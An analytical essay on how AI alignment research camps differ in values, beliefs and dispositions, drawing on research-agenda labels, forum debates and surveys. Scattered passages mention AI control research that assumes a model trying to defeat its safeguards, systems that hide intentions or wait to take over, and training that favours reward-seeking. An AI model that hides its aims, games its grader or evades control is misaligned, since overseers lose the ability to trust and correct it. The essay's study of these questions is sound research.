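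Process rules can fail too. Casper and colleagues call the harm from registering too many companies practically negligible. That is plausible for a registration form, but less so for a long risk assessment based on poor tests, which could reassure officials without telling them much. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, worry that AI researchers publish so quickly, and check one another's results so little, that policymakers can't form a reliable view of the risks. They want governments to demand better research, including studies with more statistical power, plans registered in advance and published negative results. These requirements would fit among the 15 goals because they are also rules about how people produce evidence.

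Even good evidence can't settle every question before policymakers have to act. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that governance can't rest only on estimated probabilities when a harm might be irreversible and has little precedent. It tells policymakers to treat its findings as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling", meaning a starting point for tracking the danger rather than a limit on how bad it could get.

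### Persuading officials and solving the problem

Kosoy's remark that regulation only provides more time suggests an objection to the whole camp. Researchers who need to persuade officials have a reason to choose problems that officials already recognize and measures that are easy to write into law. They could solve those problems and get those measures adopted without bringing anyone closer to knowing how to align a powerful system. Reuel and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say technical governance doesn't aim to make AI systems safer directly, and that solving every problem on their list would still not solve AI governance.

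The Transluce researcher also criticizes policy work that is "untethered from technical solutions", but thinks alignment work inside companies has the opposite weakness, because it does little to change the commercial pressures that determine whether anyone uses it. The researcher cites methane as a case where measurement gave companies a reason to act. Oil and gas operations leaked large amounts of it until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union requires satellite-verified standards for fuel imports.

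Casper made a related argument at the FAR.AI conference. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, an image generator with careful safeguards. Four months later another developer released Stable Diffusion openly and without content filtering, and within two days it was the main tool for making sexual images of people without their consent. OpenAI's safeguards on its own system did not prevent this harm. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, likewise say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

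These replies work well when a solution exists but some companies don't use it. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests for extreme persuasion, such as recruiting someone into a terrorist group, while several rival models almost never did. A required test before release could have caught that, and Google's next version had largely fixed it. Nobody has a comparable fix for a system that is more capable than its overseers and hides its intentions. For that danger, governance researchers can mainly offer more time, by finding ways to slow development and to verify that companies and countries have slowed down. The employees who signed the July letter wanted the government to prepare for this.

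## How well the four camps match the four values

Researchers often defend their work with values that people associate with another camp. Gao wants full mechanistic understanding partly for its generality, because it should carry over to unfamiliar systems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team picks projects it can test on a measurable task. A few examples can't show how common this overlap is. A better check would use a long list of research projects that someone else has already sorted.

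### Ngo's grid

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a way to tell which research helps prevent AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. He sorted research by two properties rather than by its effects, because breakthroughs tend to help many fields at once and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good.

Most machine learning research tries to improve how a model performs on average. Ngo thinks alignment researchers should care more about the worst thing a model might do, which may happen rarely and mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Software security has the same problem, since a program can work well for nearly every user and still fail against an attacker who looks for the one input that breaks it. Ngo also put a "pessimistic" case between the average case and the worst case.

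The other property is the approach. Suppose a language model sometimes lies. An engineer tries training methods until it lies less. A behaviorist works out which situations make it lie, and a cognitivist looks for the internal computation that produces the lie. Ngo took the terms "behaviorist" and "cognitivist" from psychology. Behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner studied only stimulus and response, until critics such as Noam Chomsky argued that this couldn't explain how people understand new sentences.

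Three approaches and three cases make a nine-cell grid. Ngo would be more inclined to call work "alignment research" the closer it is to the worst-case, cognitivist corner, and "capabilities research" the closer it is to the average-case, engineering corner. So the grid began as an argument for certain values, and Ngo admitted that placing a field in it is subjective.

It also has no axis for tractability, although Ngo agreed in discussion that feasibility should count too. One commenter wanted to reframe both axes and add more. They separated robust research from precise research, citing some of Christiano's work as an attempt at robustness that lacked precision, and wanted theories to cover the human as well as the AI system. The commenter would once have preferred research that nobody could apply soon, because it is safer to fit the dangerous parts of a machine last. With less time available,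 they thought researchers might have to give up that preference, so a changed forecast could make near-term usefulness an advantage instead of a drawback.

### Labels for 51 research agendas

Arb Research used Ngo's scheme in its review of technical AI safety in 2025, which divides the field into about 70 research agendas. It added a fourth approach, mathematics and philosophy, for work that provides concepts to the other three.

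The review also changed what the cases mean. Ngo uses "worst case" to mean the worst behavior of a given model, while the review uses it to mean a world where alignment is extremely hard and AI systems commonly seek power and can deceive people at the first attempt. An agenda could therefore be labeled worst-case either because its researchers set a demanding standard of safety or because they expect alignment to be extremely hard.

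In the table below, prosaic empirical alignment covers the review's sections on evaluations and "black-box" safety, which means working on a model's behavior without studying its internals. Mechanistic interpretability covers the "white-box" section, and agent foundations covers the theory section. The table includes 51 of the 55 agendas in those sections, leaving out mild optimization, AGI metrics, representation geometry and pragmatic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists an approach (cognitive) for the last of these but no target case.

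| Label | Prosaic empirical alignment | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agendas counted** | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| Engineering | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioral | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Mathematics or philosophy | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Several approaches, or varies | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Target: average case** | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| **Target: pessimistic case** | 9 | 4 | 3 |
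| **Target: worst case** | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| **Target: mixed or varies** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some of this fits the usual picture. Every agenda labeled purely as engineering is in the prosaic camp, most interpretability agendas are cognitive, and no theory agenda prepares for the average case.

But the cognitive label, the scheme's closest match to mechanistic understanding, doesn't separate interpretability from agent foundations. More than half of the theory agendas also have it, including "agent foundations" and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Perhaps both camps want to know how a mind works and differ mainly in whether they start from a particular network or from a definition. Or the reviewers may have used the label loosely, since "providing concepts for the other approaches" describes much of agent foundations.

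The prosaic camp is also more varied than its reputation suggests. Nearly half of its agendas prepare for the pessimistic or worst case. AI control researchers, for example, study how to get useful work from a model while assuming that it is trying to defeat its safeguards. They run experiments on current models, but they choose what to test by imagining a much more hostile one.

### Does approach predict target case?

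The same 51 agendas can also show whether a researcher's way of working goes with the danger they prepare for.

| Approach | Average | Pessimistic | Worst | Mixed or varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioral | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cognitive | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Mathematics or philosophy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Several approaches, or varies | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Guessing "average case" for every agenda would be right for 18 of them. Guessing the most common target case for each agenda's approach would be right for 27, and guessing the most common one for its camp would be right for 25. Approach therefore predicts target case moderately well, mostly because engineering agendas tend to target the average case and cognitive agendas the harder cases. Behavioral agendas are spread across all three cases.

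Even this moderate link may be overstated. The same reviewers assigned both labels, using a grid whose author had already singled out two opposite corners. They spent about two hours on each entry, and Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* calls the labels a "best guess". However, the reviewers did ask 50 technical researchers to check the parts those researchers knew best.

At least one researcher has disputed a label. In a comment on the previous year's edition, *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024*, the person responsible for the "Altair agent foundations" entry wrote that its target was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". The 2025 edition again labels its broader agent foundations entry worst-case. Outsiders may tend to assume that anyone doing abstract theory expects the worst case.

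A paper's classification can depend heavily on which agenda the reviewers file it under. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) based on debates between AI systems. Arb Research lists the paper under three agendas with different labels: iterative alignment (average-case), debate (worst-case) and asymptotic guarantees (pessimistic).

### Staff numbers and missing work

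The table counts agendas, so a project with three people affects the totals as much as one with hundreds. Iterative alignment, with an estimated 500 or more full-time staff, counts once. Counting its variants separately would raise the average-case engineering total, since Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) also labels model steering as average-case and engineering.

The other prosaic agendas with staff estimates of 100 or more people are safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. All three are labelled average-case. Eight of the nine theory agendas have staff estimates, which total only 14 to 73 people. The prosaic camp therefore looks much more like its stereotype when measured by people instead of agendas.

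These sums are rough because one person can work on several agendas. For example, Arb Research lists the same ten example names for pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability". It also says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", which means problems that people can already write papers about, so it probably underestimates the amount of unfinished theory.

Governance-focused work is almost entirely missing because the review excludes policy, strategy, standards and legislation. We therefore can't use the labels to test whether that camp gives special weight to near-term tractability. The only support for that idea comes from the camp's own arguments about deadlines. The border between governance and prosaic experimental work is also unclear, since Arb Research justifies capability evaluations partly by their use to regulators. Building these evaluations falls under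 prosaic experimental work in the table above, but a researcher who builds them might describe the same job as governance.

### Theory that makes predictions

Some recent projects serve two of the four values without difficulty. Such projects should be rare and awkward if each camp cared about only one value.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij and other researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, will favor strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

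A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of coding task. A trick that works only on that kind of task can earn reward in every round, and so can the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the 1,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each narrow trick can earn reward in only 100 rounds, while the general strategy can still earn it in all 1,000. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so the general strategy now has an advantage.

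Researchers could test the prediction by training two copies of a current model with equal computing power, one on a narrow set of tasks and one on a varied set. They could then apply the measure that Højmark and colleagues used to compare how strongly the copies side with their graders. If the copy trained on varied tasks sided with its grader no more than the other copy did, that would be evidence against the prediction.

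The framework is less general than a theorem about all possible agents, because it concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning. But it is more general than an experiment on four checkpoints of o3, because it could apply to models that nobody has trained yet. A theorist can therefore get some testability and some generality, the two values that divided the invented advisers, by giving up claims about agents that developers are unlikely to build.

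### Debate between AI systems

Research on debate combines theory and experiment in another way. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge, often a person, decides between them. Researchers hope that true claims are easier to defend convincingly than false ones, which would let people get reliable answers from systems they don't trust.

Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge has time to check only one of them. One system states a wrong total. Its opponent demands a subtotal for each half of the list. The subtotals must add up to the stated total or the judge will notice, so at least one is also wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half and demands that the first system split it again. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge can catch the error by comparing that number with the list, without ever having been able to do the whole sum.

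This argument is rigorous and would work just as well for systems far more capable than today's. But it depends on conditions that real questions may not meet. The honest debater has to know where the error is, and the question has to break into parts that someone can check. It is harder to break down the question of whether a medicine is worth its side effects than to break down a sum, and a persuasive debater might mislead the judge at any step. Researchers can prove what follows if judges behave as the argument assumes, but they have to run experiments to find out whether judges do.

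Debate is hard to assign to one camp. Arb Research labels it as both engineering and cognitive, with a worst-case target, and the papers Arb lists include both theory and experiments. Brown-Cohen and Irving propose new rules for debates, while Rahman and colleagues examine whether AI debates help people assess controversial claims. The theorists need the experiments to learn whether their assumptions hold, and the experimenters need the theory as a reason to expect that results with today's debaters will also apply to stronger ones.

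### Do the camps hold different values?

The camp labels describe what researchers do, and people with the same values can do very different work. In *Theoretical Virtues*, Schindler (2021) surveyed natural scientists, social scientists and philosophers about the qualities that make a theory good, and the three groups largely agreed on how to rank them.

The three groups also agreed on some fine distinctions. All three regarded unification, or explaining many different things with one theory, as an epistemic virtue separate from simplicity. There was some evidence that scientists see simplicity as an epistemic virtue too. Philosophers divide simplicity into syntactic parsimony (having few, simple principles) and ontological parsimony (assuming few kinds of things). All three groups considered syntactic parsimony more important.

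Schindler found that natural and social scientists rank the virtues in much the same order, even though they work on very different problems, often with very different tools. This is a good reason not to infer values from methods. Alignment camps are much closer to one another than physics is to sociology, so it would be a little surprising if their rankings differed more.

However, the survey can't settle the matter for alignment. It was about accepting and believing theories, while alignment researchers mostly disagree about which projects to pursue. Two groups can also agree on average while individuals within each disagree sharply. Alignment researchers did rank research directions in the 2024 AE Studio survey, but that can't substitute for a ranking of virtues, because someone may rank a direction low only because they expect it to fail.

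Researchers who agree on a ranking can also have the problem Kuhn described, in which scientists share a criterion but apply it differently. An experimenter may call a result general if it holds for models from several companies, while an interpretability researcher may want to see the same mechanism in several networks. Kosoy thinks a general theory should cover intelligent agents of any design, and a governance researcher may be content with a rule that still works after the next model comes out. All four could rank generality first and still disagree about whether a particular paper achieves it.

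Rigor varies in the same way. In agent foundations it usually means proof. Højmark and colleagues sought it by using control groups and checking their measure on models whose motives they had chosen. Reuel's complaint that the test of a benefits-screening agent was imprecise was also about rigor. It would therefore be misleading to credit only the theorists with valuing it.

The usual pairing of camps with values is a fair guide to what each camp's typical work does best, but a poor guide to what its members care about. The evidence is consistent with researchers across the camps sharing most of their values and applying them to different objects, though they may also weight those values differently. Testing for different weights would require showing researchers from every camp the same pairs of project descriptions, with each pair differing in only two qualities, and measuring how much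 of one quality each person would give up to get more of the other.

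## Different values or different beliefs about the problem

Without a controlled test like that, people tend to infer researchers' values from the projects they choose. This is unreliable because researchers can change their beliefs, and so choose different projects, while keeping the same values.

### How beliefs can reverse a choice

The funder in the earlier example is choosing between an experiment on current models and a theorem about idealized agents. If the experimentalist decides that tests on current models provide little evidence about future ones, and lowers the experiment's testability score from 9 to 2, the experiment's total falls from 6.9 to 3.4. The theorem, with 3.9, then ranks higher, although the weights haven't changed. The experiment's total is 2.4 + 0.5*t*, where *t* is its testability score, so the recommendation changes when *t* falls below 3.

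The theorist might also come to prefer the experiment after learning that most real systems violate the theorem's assumptions. If the theorist then lowered the theorem's generality score from 9 to 4, its total would fall from 6.9 to 3.9, below the experiment's 4.2. A higher testability score for the experiment wouldn't be enough, because the theorist gives testability a weight of only 0.1. Even a perfect 10 would raise the experiment's total to just 4.3.

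| Weights | Belief | Experiment | Theorem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimentalist's | Current models are a good guide | 6.9 | 3.9 | Experiment |
| Experimentalist's | Current models are a poor guide | 3.4 | 3.9 | Theorem |
| Theorist's | The theorem covers most real systems | 4.2 | 6.9 | Theorem |
| Theorist's | The theorem covers few real systems | 4.2 | 3.9 | Experiment |

Either set of weights can lead to either project, so a funder who knows only the recommendation can't work out the values behind it.

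Alignment researchers disagree about how much they can learn about artificial general intelligence (AGI) from current models. The forum post *Disagreements about Alignment* describes views ranging from the belief that anyone who can align today's systems can align AGI to the belief that success with today's systems gives no information about AGI. The post calls this disagreement perhaps the biggest barrier to giving the field a sound basis.

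Rival alignment strategies may differ only in what they predict about AI systems that nobody has built, in which case researchers can't yet settle the disagreement by experiment, as they eventually can in most sciences. A disagreement about facts can therefore last for years, which makes it easy to mistake for a disagreement about values.

People can also favor experiments that they don't expect to answer the main question. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thinks a core question is whether an AI system behaves well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, he says the natural test would be to let the system gain enough power to take over easily and see whether it did. That was never an option, so researchers use substitutes that give answers sooner.

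### Ngo and Shah on small steps

When DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, Richard Ngo and Shah argued in the comments about why researchers make such choices.

Ngo thought a generation of safety researchers had become "marginalist", looking for modest improvements instead of trying to understand intelligence. Newton and Darwin, he wrote, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and they would have been worse off if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. It looked to him as if everyone had given up, and much of the field no longer seemed to be attempting anything that could solve the problem.

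Shah replied that some people simply believe smaller steps can reduce the risk substantially. He thought the vast majority of the world's progress came from such steps. His examples included AI control and monitoring the reasoning that models write down. He argued that such work could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance.

Ngo then conceded that the term "marginalist" had mixed up two groups. Some people had stopped trying to make models more aligned and were working mainly for political effect. Others were still trying to do so, but were working as engineers. Ngo wanted more people to work as scientists, on projects that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success they could recognize beforehand.

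Shah had also misread Ngo. He had inferred from Ngo's research preferences that Ngo thought an AI catastrophe was likely, but Ngo put the chance below 50%. Shah explained that he expects success in complex situations to follow a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. For example, let the chance that AI goes well be 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* measures how well prepared people are. A small step that adds 0.5 to *x* raises the chance from 50% to 62% if *x* starts at 0, but only from 1.8% to 2.9% if it starts at −4. Someone who thinks the odds are fairly even should therefore expect small steps to help a good deal, so Shah had assumed that anyone who dismissed them must think the odds were terrible.

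But Ngo was unsure whether evaluations, almost all governance work, or training models on human feedback had done more good than harm. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of the field that seemed "robustly good" to him. Shah answered that any part of the field, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but that the engineering work still reduces risk substantially on average. Shah said that if Ngo meant people should avoid work that might backfire even when its average effect is good, then they disagreed about decision theory.

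Suppose one project has a 60% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by 1 point. Another has a 20% chance of reducing the risk by 5 points and otherwise does nothing. The first reduces the risk by 1.4 points on average and the second by 1 point. Someone who goes by the average chooses the first project, while someone who refuses to take a large chance of doing harm chooses the second, even if they agree on the probabilities. These two people differ in how much they value caution, which isn't one of the four values that people usually associate with the camps.

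Neither Ngo nor Shah gave probabilities for particular projects, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree about caution and how much about facts. But each knew the field well and still drew a wrong conclusion from the kind of research other people favored.

People don't always recommend the approach they say they prefer. Another commenter said that open-ended curiosity had generally driven their own work, but they hesitated to encourage it in others because they suspected it had also driven most of AI's progress and so helped create the danger.

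### Field's survey of AI experts

If beliefs can reverse a choice, it helps to know how they vary with people's background. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in Cambridge.

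Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

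These are the average ratings for four of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

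The first three statements are mostly about what AI is like or will become, and the safety researchers differed from both other groups by more than a point on each. The fourth is closer to a judgment about what is worth doing, and the groups nearly agreed on it. People in industry rejected it most firmly, although they were also the most likely to call the risks overstated. So people can disagree sharply about the danger but agree that safety work is worthwhile.

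Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. 21% knew Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better were less likely to think that we can always turn AI off. The correlation was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the answers.

Field suggests that some people may be skeptical of AI safety because they haven't encountered its arguments, rather than because they reject them. The correlation fits this explanation, but it would also appear if people who were already worried had read more. The survey also tested the effect of reading by giving each respondent a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about AI or other technology and one ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. One passage is a weak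 test of what years of reading might do, but the result counts against the idea that skeptics only need to hear the argument once.

The survey can't show whether the alignment camps hold different beliefs. Ten safety researchers are too few to divide into camps, and Field didn't ask which kinds of alignment research people preferred. The answers also predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed many minds, especially among the 42% who thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

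But the clusters suggest that beliefs about AI come in sets. In the two-proposal example, only one score changed at a time. A real adviser who began to think of AI as an agent rather than a tool would probably change several scores at once, and others might think the adviser's values had changed.

### Three changes of direction

When a researcher changes direction, we can compare what they said before and after the move. This works best with statements made at the time, because people who explain a decision years later know how it turned out. Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field, warns that the future could go in so many ways that people can easily find a reason to think their preferred work is important.

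Paul Christiano has worked in several camps. According to Ngo's history, he was doing significant alignment research by 2013 and wrote several papers on agent foundations. In November 2016 he published his case for working on prosaic AI. He then worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. He later worked in government and returned to theory.

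His beliefs seem to have changed before his work did. The 2016 argument was mainly about how people would probably build advanced AI, and it came before the experiments with large language models. In 2018 he argued that AI would improve gradually, which is another reason to expect experiments on current systems to be informative. Neither argument implies that he cared less about proof than before.

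The same beliefs don't explain why Christiano went back to theory, since Ngo, who criticizes much of his work, thinks he turned out to be right on both points. But even in 2016 Christiano thought that useful experiments required good ideas first, so he may have wanted theory and experiments for the same purpose all along. Anyone who inferred his values from what he was working on at the time would have had to change their mind several times.

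Christiano and others justified their work on RLHF as a first step toward supervising systems too capable for people to check directly. Ngo objects that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have done almost the same experiments. Ngo considers this suspicious, and it may be, but it also means we can't tell from the papers alone which purpose the researchers had.

MIRI was still pursuing deconfusion in 2018, but later moved from theory to governance because it expected to run out of time. Its forecast had changed, and it did not say that it had come to value rigor less. Vanessa Kosoy, who also wants a mathematical theory of agents but expected to have decades to develop one, has kept working on it.

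MIRI's forecast may be only part of the explanation. MIRI may also have become less hopeful about the theory itself, because its work had produced mostly abstract arguments. Ngo says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer thinks fundamental progress toward understanding intelligence is plausible. Ngo disagrees, and admires the old ambition. An organization can also change direction without anyone changing their mind, if some people leave and others join.

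Ngo moved the other way, from AI companies to agent foundations. He was at DeepMind by 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021. He now says money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. So circumstances mattered at the start, though this is his own judgment, made after he had turned against much of what the companies did.

Ngo gives several beliefs as reasons for his present work. He thinks people could use a deep theory of intelligence to align neural networks built without one. In his view, Christiano's framework left out this possibility because it treated understanding intelligence as mainly useful for building an aligned AI from scratch. Ngo also believes that such theories exist and that people can find them. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), he says this belief was a major reason he accepted a job in agent foundations at Resolution, a research organization.

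Resolution later withdrew the offer because it worried that Ngo's public political statements would put off other recruits. His research had already been moving toward more foundational questions than he had expected, so the job can't have started the change. He also implies that, unlike many younger researchers, he has enough money to pursue unpopular questions.

Ngo comes closest of the three to describing a change in values. In the exchange with Shah, he said he once didn't care whether researchers could know in advance that an approach would work, but had changed his mind. Even this change may depend on a belief, since Ngo has come to distrust nearly everyone's estimates of how their work will affect the world, including his own. Someone who can't trust such estimates has a good reason to prefer work whose success is easier to recognize.

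While writing his history, Ngo reread an old post by Adam Shimi from the debate over criticizing AI companies and discovered that he had strongly voted against the post. The vote is a record from the time, but Ngo worked out the reason he gives for it, that he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, years later.

### Questions that separate values from beliefs

One way to tell different values from different beliefs is to ask researchers to imagine that a disputed belief has been settled. Suppose the funder tells all the advisers to assume the experiment would reveal a great deal about future systems. The adviser who recommended the theorem only because of doubts about current models would switch to the experiment, while the theorist would still choose the theorem.

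We can also ask what someone would work on if they knew that AI progress would be slow. A person who would switch from evaluations to theory if dangerous AI were 50 years away probably doesn't prefer evaluations for their own sake. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues say their urgency comes partly from the chance that AGI will arrive within two to five years, but that they would still want quick feedback if it were 20 years away. So their forecast explains only some of their approach.

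Nanda and colleagues give a factual reason for a preference that might look like a value. They think research with feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. If they would keep their approach even after learning that long projects without feedback had succeeded just as often, that would be better evidence that they value feedback for its own sake.

Researchers' choice of problems also depends on their skills. The DeepMind team chooses problems partly based on what its members can do better than other people. A mathematician might think experiments matter more than theorems but still prove theorems, because they would be a poor experimenter. Asking researchers which project they would fund if somebody else did the work would remove the effect of their own skills.

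*Disagreements about Alignment* suggests that researchers try to agree on whether a line of work would help to align AGI if it succeeded, without having to agree that it is the most promising. For example, two people might agree that a complete theory of agency would help enormously, but disagree about whether anyone can produce one in ten years. They could then argue directly about feasibility.

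People may answer such questions badly, because it is hard to predict what you would do in a world you don't expect. Ngo proposes something easier to check, which is for researchers to say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on. Later, they would either admit that those beliefs were wrong or explain why the decisions no longer depended on them. Suppose someone writes in 2026 that they run experiments because the next generation of models will resemble this one. If the next generation turns out to be very different and they continue the same experiments for a new reason, the original belief probably wasn't why they kept running them.

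Even a sincere answer may not show where a belief came from. A commenter on *What just happened?* argues that money and status can gradually change people's beliefs until the rewarding choice also seems right. Someone whose beliefs had changed this way could truthfully say that they chose their work because of those beliefs.

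## Evidence that the differences are stable personal dispositions

Besides money and status, the way a person thinks may shape their sincere beliefs by affecting which arguments convince them. A disposition is a lasting trait, such as tolerance of ambiguity, that someone has before they take a job and outside it. Kuhn named personality as a cause of scientific disagreement without examining it, but psychologists have since tried to measure its effect.

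### Why dispositions might matter

Some people enjoy a question that nobody has managed to state properly, while others can't get interested until they know what an answer would look like. If both kinds become alignment researchers, the first may drift toward agent foundations and the second toward experiments, without either having a firm view about future AI. Each gets better at the work they enjoy and comes to find the kind of evidence it produces the most convincing.

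If the differences are stable personal dispositions, moving every grant from experiments to theory wouldn't turn experimenters into theorists. Some would leave the field. Others would keep running experiments but describe them as theory, and the same camps would soon form again.

Other fields offer some support for this. Cognitive scientists have long debated whether mental pictures play a real part in thinking or are mostly a by-product. Sulik, Rim and colleagues, in *Differences in psychologists' cognitive traits are associated with scientific divides*, cite earlier work linking researchers' positions to how vivid their own mental pictures were. Someone who sees almost nothing in their mind's eye has an understandable reason to doubt that thinking depends on pictures, and more data about other people may not remove the doubt. Sulik and colleagues add that graduate students usually choose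 their labs, so a student may already think like the other members before training starts.

If the differences are stable personal dispositions, people's traits before they enter the field should predict which camp they join, and most people should stay in that camp. Christiano has moved between theory and experiments more than once, which doesn't fit well, but he is only one person.

### A survey of 7,973 psychologists

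Sulik and colleagues emailed a survey to 278,692 addresses of people who had published in psychology journals, and 7,973 people completed it, a response rate of about 3%. Respondents had published more, and more recently, than non-respondents.

The survey covered 16 disputed themes. For each one, respondents moved a slider between two opposing statements, such as whether or not neurobiology is the key to understanding behavior. They came close to consensus on some themes. For example, most thought rational self-interest is a poor model of how people behave. But they were split on whether things like short-term memory really exist or are only theoretical constructs.

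Respondents also filled in questionnaires about how much they enjoy hard thinking, how much they need structure and planning, how broad their interests are, how much they rely on words or pictures, and how well they can imagine objects or rotate shapes in their heads. The tolerance-of-ambiguity scale measures how much people like tasks that lack clear structure. People score lower on it if they agree that a problem has little attraction when it doesn't seem to have a solution.

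Tolerance of ambiguity was related to more of the themes than any other trait. These are some of the correlations:

| Theme | Correlation with tolerance of ambiguity |
|---|---|
| Rational self-interest is a good model of behavior | −0.18 |
| Constructs such as working memory really exist | −0.15 |
| Computers are a useful analogy for the mind | −0.13 |
| Mathematical models give greater understanding | −0.12 |
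| Human thinking depends on language | 0.00 |
| Explanations must include the social environment | 0.08 |
| Explanations should combine several processes | 0.12 |

These correlations are too small for anyone to reliably guess a colleague's views from them. Even the largest, −0.18, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in answers. If both measures followed a bell curve, a psychologist with above-average tolerance of ambiguity would have a 56% chance of being below average in support for the self-interest model, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

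Sulik and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to expect much stronger correlations. An earlier study found correlations of 0.28 to 0.38 between personality and broad theoretical commitments, but it compared people from fields as different as physics and anthropology, and two psychologists usually have more in common than a physicist and an anthropologist do. Sulik and colleagues' results are also unlikely to be noise, because the sample was large, they used a strict threshold to allow for the many correlations they tested, and the same themes grouped together in different analyses.

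### Traits among people who do similar research

The correlations could instead arise because people who tolerate ambiguity go into social psychology and pick up their views there. To check, Sulik and colleagues tested whether, among people who do similar research, those with similar traits also hold similar views.

They measured similarity by treating each person's answers as a list of numbers. If one person's list is *a*₁, *a*₂, … and another's is *b*₁, *b*₂, …, their cosine similarity is

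(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / [√(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …) × √(*b*₁² + *b*₂² + …)].

Suppose there are only two themes, and we record how far each answer is above or below the average. Someone who answers (2, 1) and someone who answers (1, 2) have a similarity of 4/5, or 0.8. The similarity is 0 between (2, 1) and (−1, 2), and −1 between (2, 1) and (−2, −1), which are opposite on both themes.

The researchers made the same calculation for traits, methods, research areas and topics. For the main analysis, they compared 6,932 people with one another, about 24 million pairs. They then estimated how well each kind of similarity predicted similar stances, holding the others constant. For respondents who consented, they also looked up publication records and compared co-authors, the wording of titles and abstracts, and the works cited.

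| Similarity in | Stances | Co-authors | Titles and abstracts | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.0455 | 0.0986 | 0.0837 | 0.2671 |
| Research areas | 0.0264 | 0.1224 | 0.0970 | 0.2992 |
| Topics | 0.0076 | 0.0393 | 0.0476 | 0.1099 |
| Traits | 0.0218 | 0.0061 | 0.0069 | 0.0031 |

In the first column, similar traits predicted similar stances about half as strongly as similar methods did, and nearly as strongly as working in the same areas. The effect is tiny in absolute terms, since pairs of researchers who were one standard deviation more alike in their traits were only about 0.02 standard deviations more alike in their stances. Sulik and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because the calculation includes every trait and theme, even those with no connection.

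Traits did much worse at predicting what psychologists published. For works cited, the figure for research areas is almost 100 times the figure for traits. Even without any controls, similarity in traits correlated at 0.10 with similarity in stances, but only 0.03 with similarity in methods and 0.01 with similarity in research areas. So psychologists with similar traits were slightly more likely to agree, but hardly more likely to do the same kind of research. If alignment researchers are like them, traits may help a little in predicting who agrees with whom, and even less in predicting who joins which camp, because the camps differ mostly in the work they do.

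### Why the survey can't show causation

Sulik and colleagues measured traits and stances at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Ten years of interviewing patients might make a psychologist more comfortable with ambiguity. Something earlier, such as an undergraduate degree, could also have affected both trait and stance. Participants also described their own traits, so someone who likes to seem open to complexity might report a high tolerance of ambiguity and also favor complex explanations.

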